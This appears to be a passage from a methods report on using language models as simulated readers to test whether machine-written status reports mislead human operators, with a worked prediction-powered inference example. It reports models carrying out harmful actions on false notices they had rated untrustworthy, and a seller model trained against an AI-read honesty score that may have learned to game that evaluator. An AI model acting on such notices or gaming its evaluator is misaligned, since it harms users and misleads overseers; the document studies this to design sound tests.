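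Part of this contrast arises because Choi and colleagues averaged all their models' answers before making these comparisons, which removes random variation, whereas each human answer came from one person on one occasion. Even so, Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a similar pattern in a single model's answers. In data from a climate experiment in 62 countries, the correlation between people's beliefs and their actions was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji told the model to reason from a psychological theory that links values, beliefs and behaviour. Telling the model to loosen the link did not reliably improve its estimates of how people would act.

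Models can act on information even after rating it untrustworthy. Kanaan and colleagues gave five models 196 false notices, such as notices about a payment or a schedule change. Each model first rated how credible a notice was and then received a user's request to act on it. Depending on the model, it carried out the harmful action for 27 to 99 percent of the notices it had rated untrustworthy. The user's request probably explains this more than belief in the notices does, because the models acted less often when the researchers removed the direct request.

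When the researchers left out the credibility rating, the models took harmful actions 15 percentage points more often on average. Asking about belief had made them more careful. A tester should therefore collect probabilities and choices in separate sessions. This would mean recruiting more people in a human study, but it adds very little cost with an AI reader.

### Accurate averages and inaccurate individuals

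The most encouraging results come from studies in which models predict the average outcome of an experiment. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers in each group and took the difference between the groups as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

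Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that the study later appeared in *Nature*. In the published version, which covers a slightly different set of effects, the correlation remained high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing results from its training data. The model also systematically overestimated effect sizes.

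An AI reader's estimates can correlate highly with results from human readers and still be consistently too large. Suppose three reports raise false belief among human readers by 2, 5 and 10 percentage points, and an AI reader predicts 4, 10 and 20. The correlation is 1, but every prediction is double the true figure. This AI reader would be useful for finding the most misleading report, but not for estimating how many people it misled.

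Other studies of average results are fairly favourable. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments, with worse results on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76 percent of the main effects, but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A tester would need to detect an interaction to show, for instance, that a status line misleads new operators but not experienced ones.

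A model can predict averages well and individuals badly. Suppose operators estimate the chance of failure on a scale from 0 to 100, their answers within each group have a standard deviation of 25, and a report lowers the average by 10 points. A model that gave each group's average as everyone's answer would be wrong by about 20 points for a typical operator. But it would predict the report's effect exactly, because the differences between individuals cancel in the average.

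Conversely, a model that predicted exactly what each operator would answer without a report, but did not account for the report, would be off by only 10 points for operators who read it and exactly right for the others. It would score much better on individual answers but predict that the report had no effect.

Li and Ji used three AI models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing people's beliefs and behaviour. The AI models predicted individual answers nearly as accurately as simple statistical models fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24. But their errors in predicting average effects were about twice as large as those of the statistical models, at roughly 9 points compared with 4. Across countries, accuracy on individual answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy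 on effects.

They also tried to choose the best prompt by its accuracy on people who had received no intervention, whose answers are often the only human data available. The prompt with the smallest individual errors, which gave the model examples of similar people's answers, made the predicted effects worse in eight of nine comparisons. So a tester has to check an AI reader against people who have read a report before approving it for this work, because matching the answers of operators who have not read one isn't enough.

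Models can predict individuals better when they know a great deal about them. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes work in which researchers built simulated versions of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 percent of her answers, her simulated version would match 68 percent. This is impressive, but it concerns stable opinions, not what people conclude from a new text. Interviewing each person for two hours would also take far longer than asking them to read a status line.

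### Which models researchers have tested

Results from one model may not apply to another. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models and 119 human experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender. The forecasts' correlation with the real results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts.

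| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| Koopman and Zuccon | GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-17B |
| Li and Ji | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude 3 Haiku |
| Borah and colleagues | Grok-4-Fast and six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Kanaan and colleagues | Gemini-3.6-Flash and four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters |
| Pohl and colleagues | The six in the table of matched predictions, and further Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models |

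Several of these studies used small or old models, so the failures they found may partly reflect those models' limited ability. The strongest evidence against that explanation comes from Pohl and colleagues, who found the same three biases in models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude-Opus-4.6. Within a family, larger models generally made smaller errors, but size did not consistently predict whether a model erred high or low overall. None of these studies tested the more capable models released since. Those models may predict people better, or they may be even harder to mislead than the people they stand in for.

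None of the studies compared people with AI readers on reports about a machine's state. Opinions on football penalties and climate policy are very different from an operator's belief about a battery, so a tester would need to repeat the comparison with the kind of report being tested.

### When related models write and read the report

If a language model writes a report and a similar model reads it, the two may have the same blind spots. Suppose a model writes "battery charge is normal", referring only to the charge. A reader from the same model family may interpret the line that narrowly and keep its estimate of failure at 15 percent, while human operators lower theirs to 5 percent. A test with AI readers would then show no effect from a line that misleads people.

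A shared mistake about the facts would be harder to notice. If both models treat voltage dips as harmless, the writer will leave them out and the reader will ignore them even when it has the full record. The reader will then give the same answers from the report as from the full record, so the measured belief gap will be zero. Only comparing those answers with the truth, such as the actual failure rate, would reveal the error.

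There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this happens, but some researchers take precautions. Kanaan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to select some of their texts, so they did not count its credibility ratings as independent evidence.

Using readers from different developers helps only with errors that the developers' models don't share. The six models that Pohl and colleagues compared came from five developers and had the same three biases. If each of six readers has a typical error of 0.10, averaging their answers reduces the error to about 0.04 if the errors are unrelated, but only to about 0.09 if they have a correlation of 0.8.

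A tester can check for this problem by having two model families each write a set of reports and then read both sets. If each family finds smaller belief gaps in its own reports than the other family does, people should read some of the reports to determine which family is right.

### Reports tuned to satisfy an AI reader

An AI reader costs so little to run that designers can test every draft of a report and keep the one with the best score. This can improve the score without helping people. Suppose ten drafts mislead people equally, but the AI reader's scores for them vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.10. On average, the best-scoring draft will appear to have a belief gap 0.15 smaller than the typical draft.

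Training a model against the score applies much more pressure. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to sell houses while keeping belief misalignment low. Its misalignment score was 0.11, about 78 percent lower than the standard version's 0.49. However, the study used the same AI-read measure to train the model and to test it. The seller may have become more honest, or it may have learned which phrases led the AI reader to give the right answers. Only a test with human buyers could settle this, and the study reports none for the trained seller.

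An AI judge's approval can differ from people's. In work by Kanaan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 8,200 of 10,800 machine-written texts as credible and worth sharing, but people who rated a selection found the accepted texts only 0.29 points more trustworthy than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. For the same event, the judge accepted 90 percent of texts written as news reports but only 45 percent of those that told the reader what to do. Rewriting a text until this judge approved might therefore mostly make it sound more like a news report.

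As with hidden decisions, the tester should keep the final test separate from the one that designers use. If the designers used an AI reader, the tester should use people for the final test, because a second AI reader may respond to the same phrases as the first.

### Correcting AI answers with a small human sample

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants can support valid conclusions about people. One way to avoid relying on the simulation alone is to use AI readers for every report, also test a random sample of the reports on people, and use the human results to correct the average from the AI readers. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

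In an invented example, the average belief gap in AI readers is 0.12 over 1,000 reports. The tester picks 100 of the reports at random and measures the belief gap in human readers. On those 100, the human gap is on average 0.05 larger than the AI gap. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 is therefore 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17.

The correction removes the AI readers' average error, whatever caused it, as long as the 100 reports are a random sample. The AI readers' contribution is to make the estimate more precise. Suppose the human gaps vary between reports with a standard deviation of 0.20, the AI gaps with 0.17, and the difference between them with 0.10. With the human results alone, the standard error would be

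0.20 / √100 = 0.020

With the AI readers, it is

√(0.17²/1,000 + 0.10²/100) ≈ 0.011

The improvement comes from the second term. People's belief gaps vary a lot from report to report, but the AI readers predict much of that variation. The remaining difference varies less, so 100 reports are enough to estimate it well. With people alone, the tester would need about 310 reports to reach the same precision.

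If the AI gaps were unrelated to the human ones, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.26, and the standard error would rise to 0.027. The tester would then do better to ignore the AI readers. A common safeguard is to use the human sample to choose a weight between 0 and 1 for the AI results, so that useless predictions get a weight near 0.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when this and several related methods improve precision in experiments. They also provide software that helps researchers choose a method and divide a budget between human participants and AI predictions. Their starting point is that replacing people with simulated participants sometimes works but is unreliable, so they mainly study ways of using AI predictions alongside human data.

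Adding 0.05 to the AI reader's answers corrects their average but doesn't make them reliable for any single report. The tester would still expect an error of about 0.10 on a typical report, some of it from chance variation among the human readers.

The average correction can also be wrong for the cases that matter most. Suppose one report in ten concerns a battery with a voltage fault. The human gap exceeds the AI gap by 0.30 for these reports and by about 0.02 for the rest. The overall difference is still about 0.05, but adding 0.05 to the AI result for faulty batteries would leave it about 0.25 too low. A random sample of 100 reports would include only about ten on faulty batteries, so the tester should have people read more of these, calculate a separate correction for them, and weight the two groups by how common they are when estimating the overall average.

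The correction applies only to the kinds of reports and readers, and the AI model, that the tester sampled. If the warehouse replaces the AI reader with a newer model, or designers rewrite the lines to improve their AI scores, the difference of 0.05 may no longer hold, and the tester will need a new human sample.
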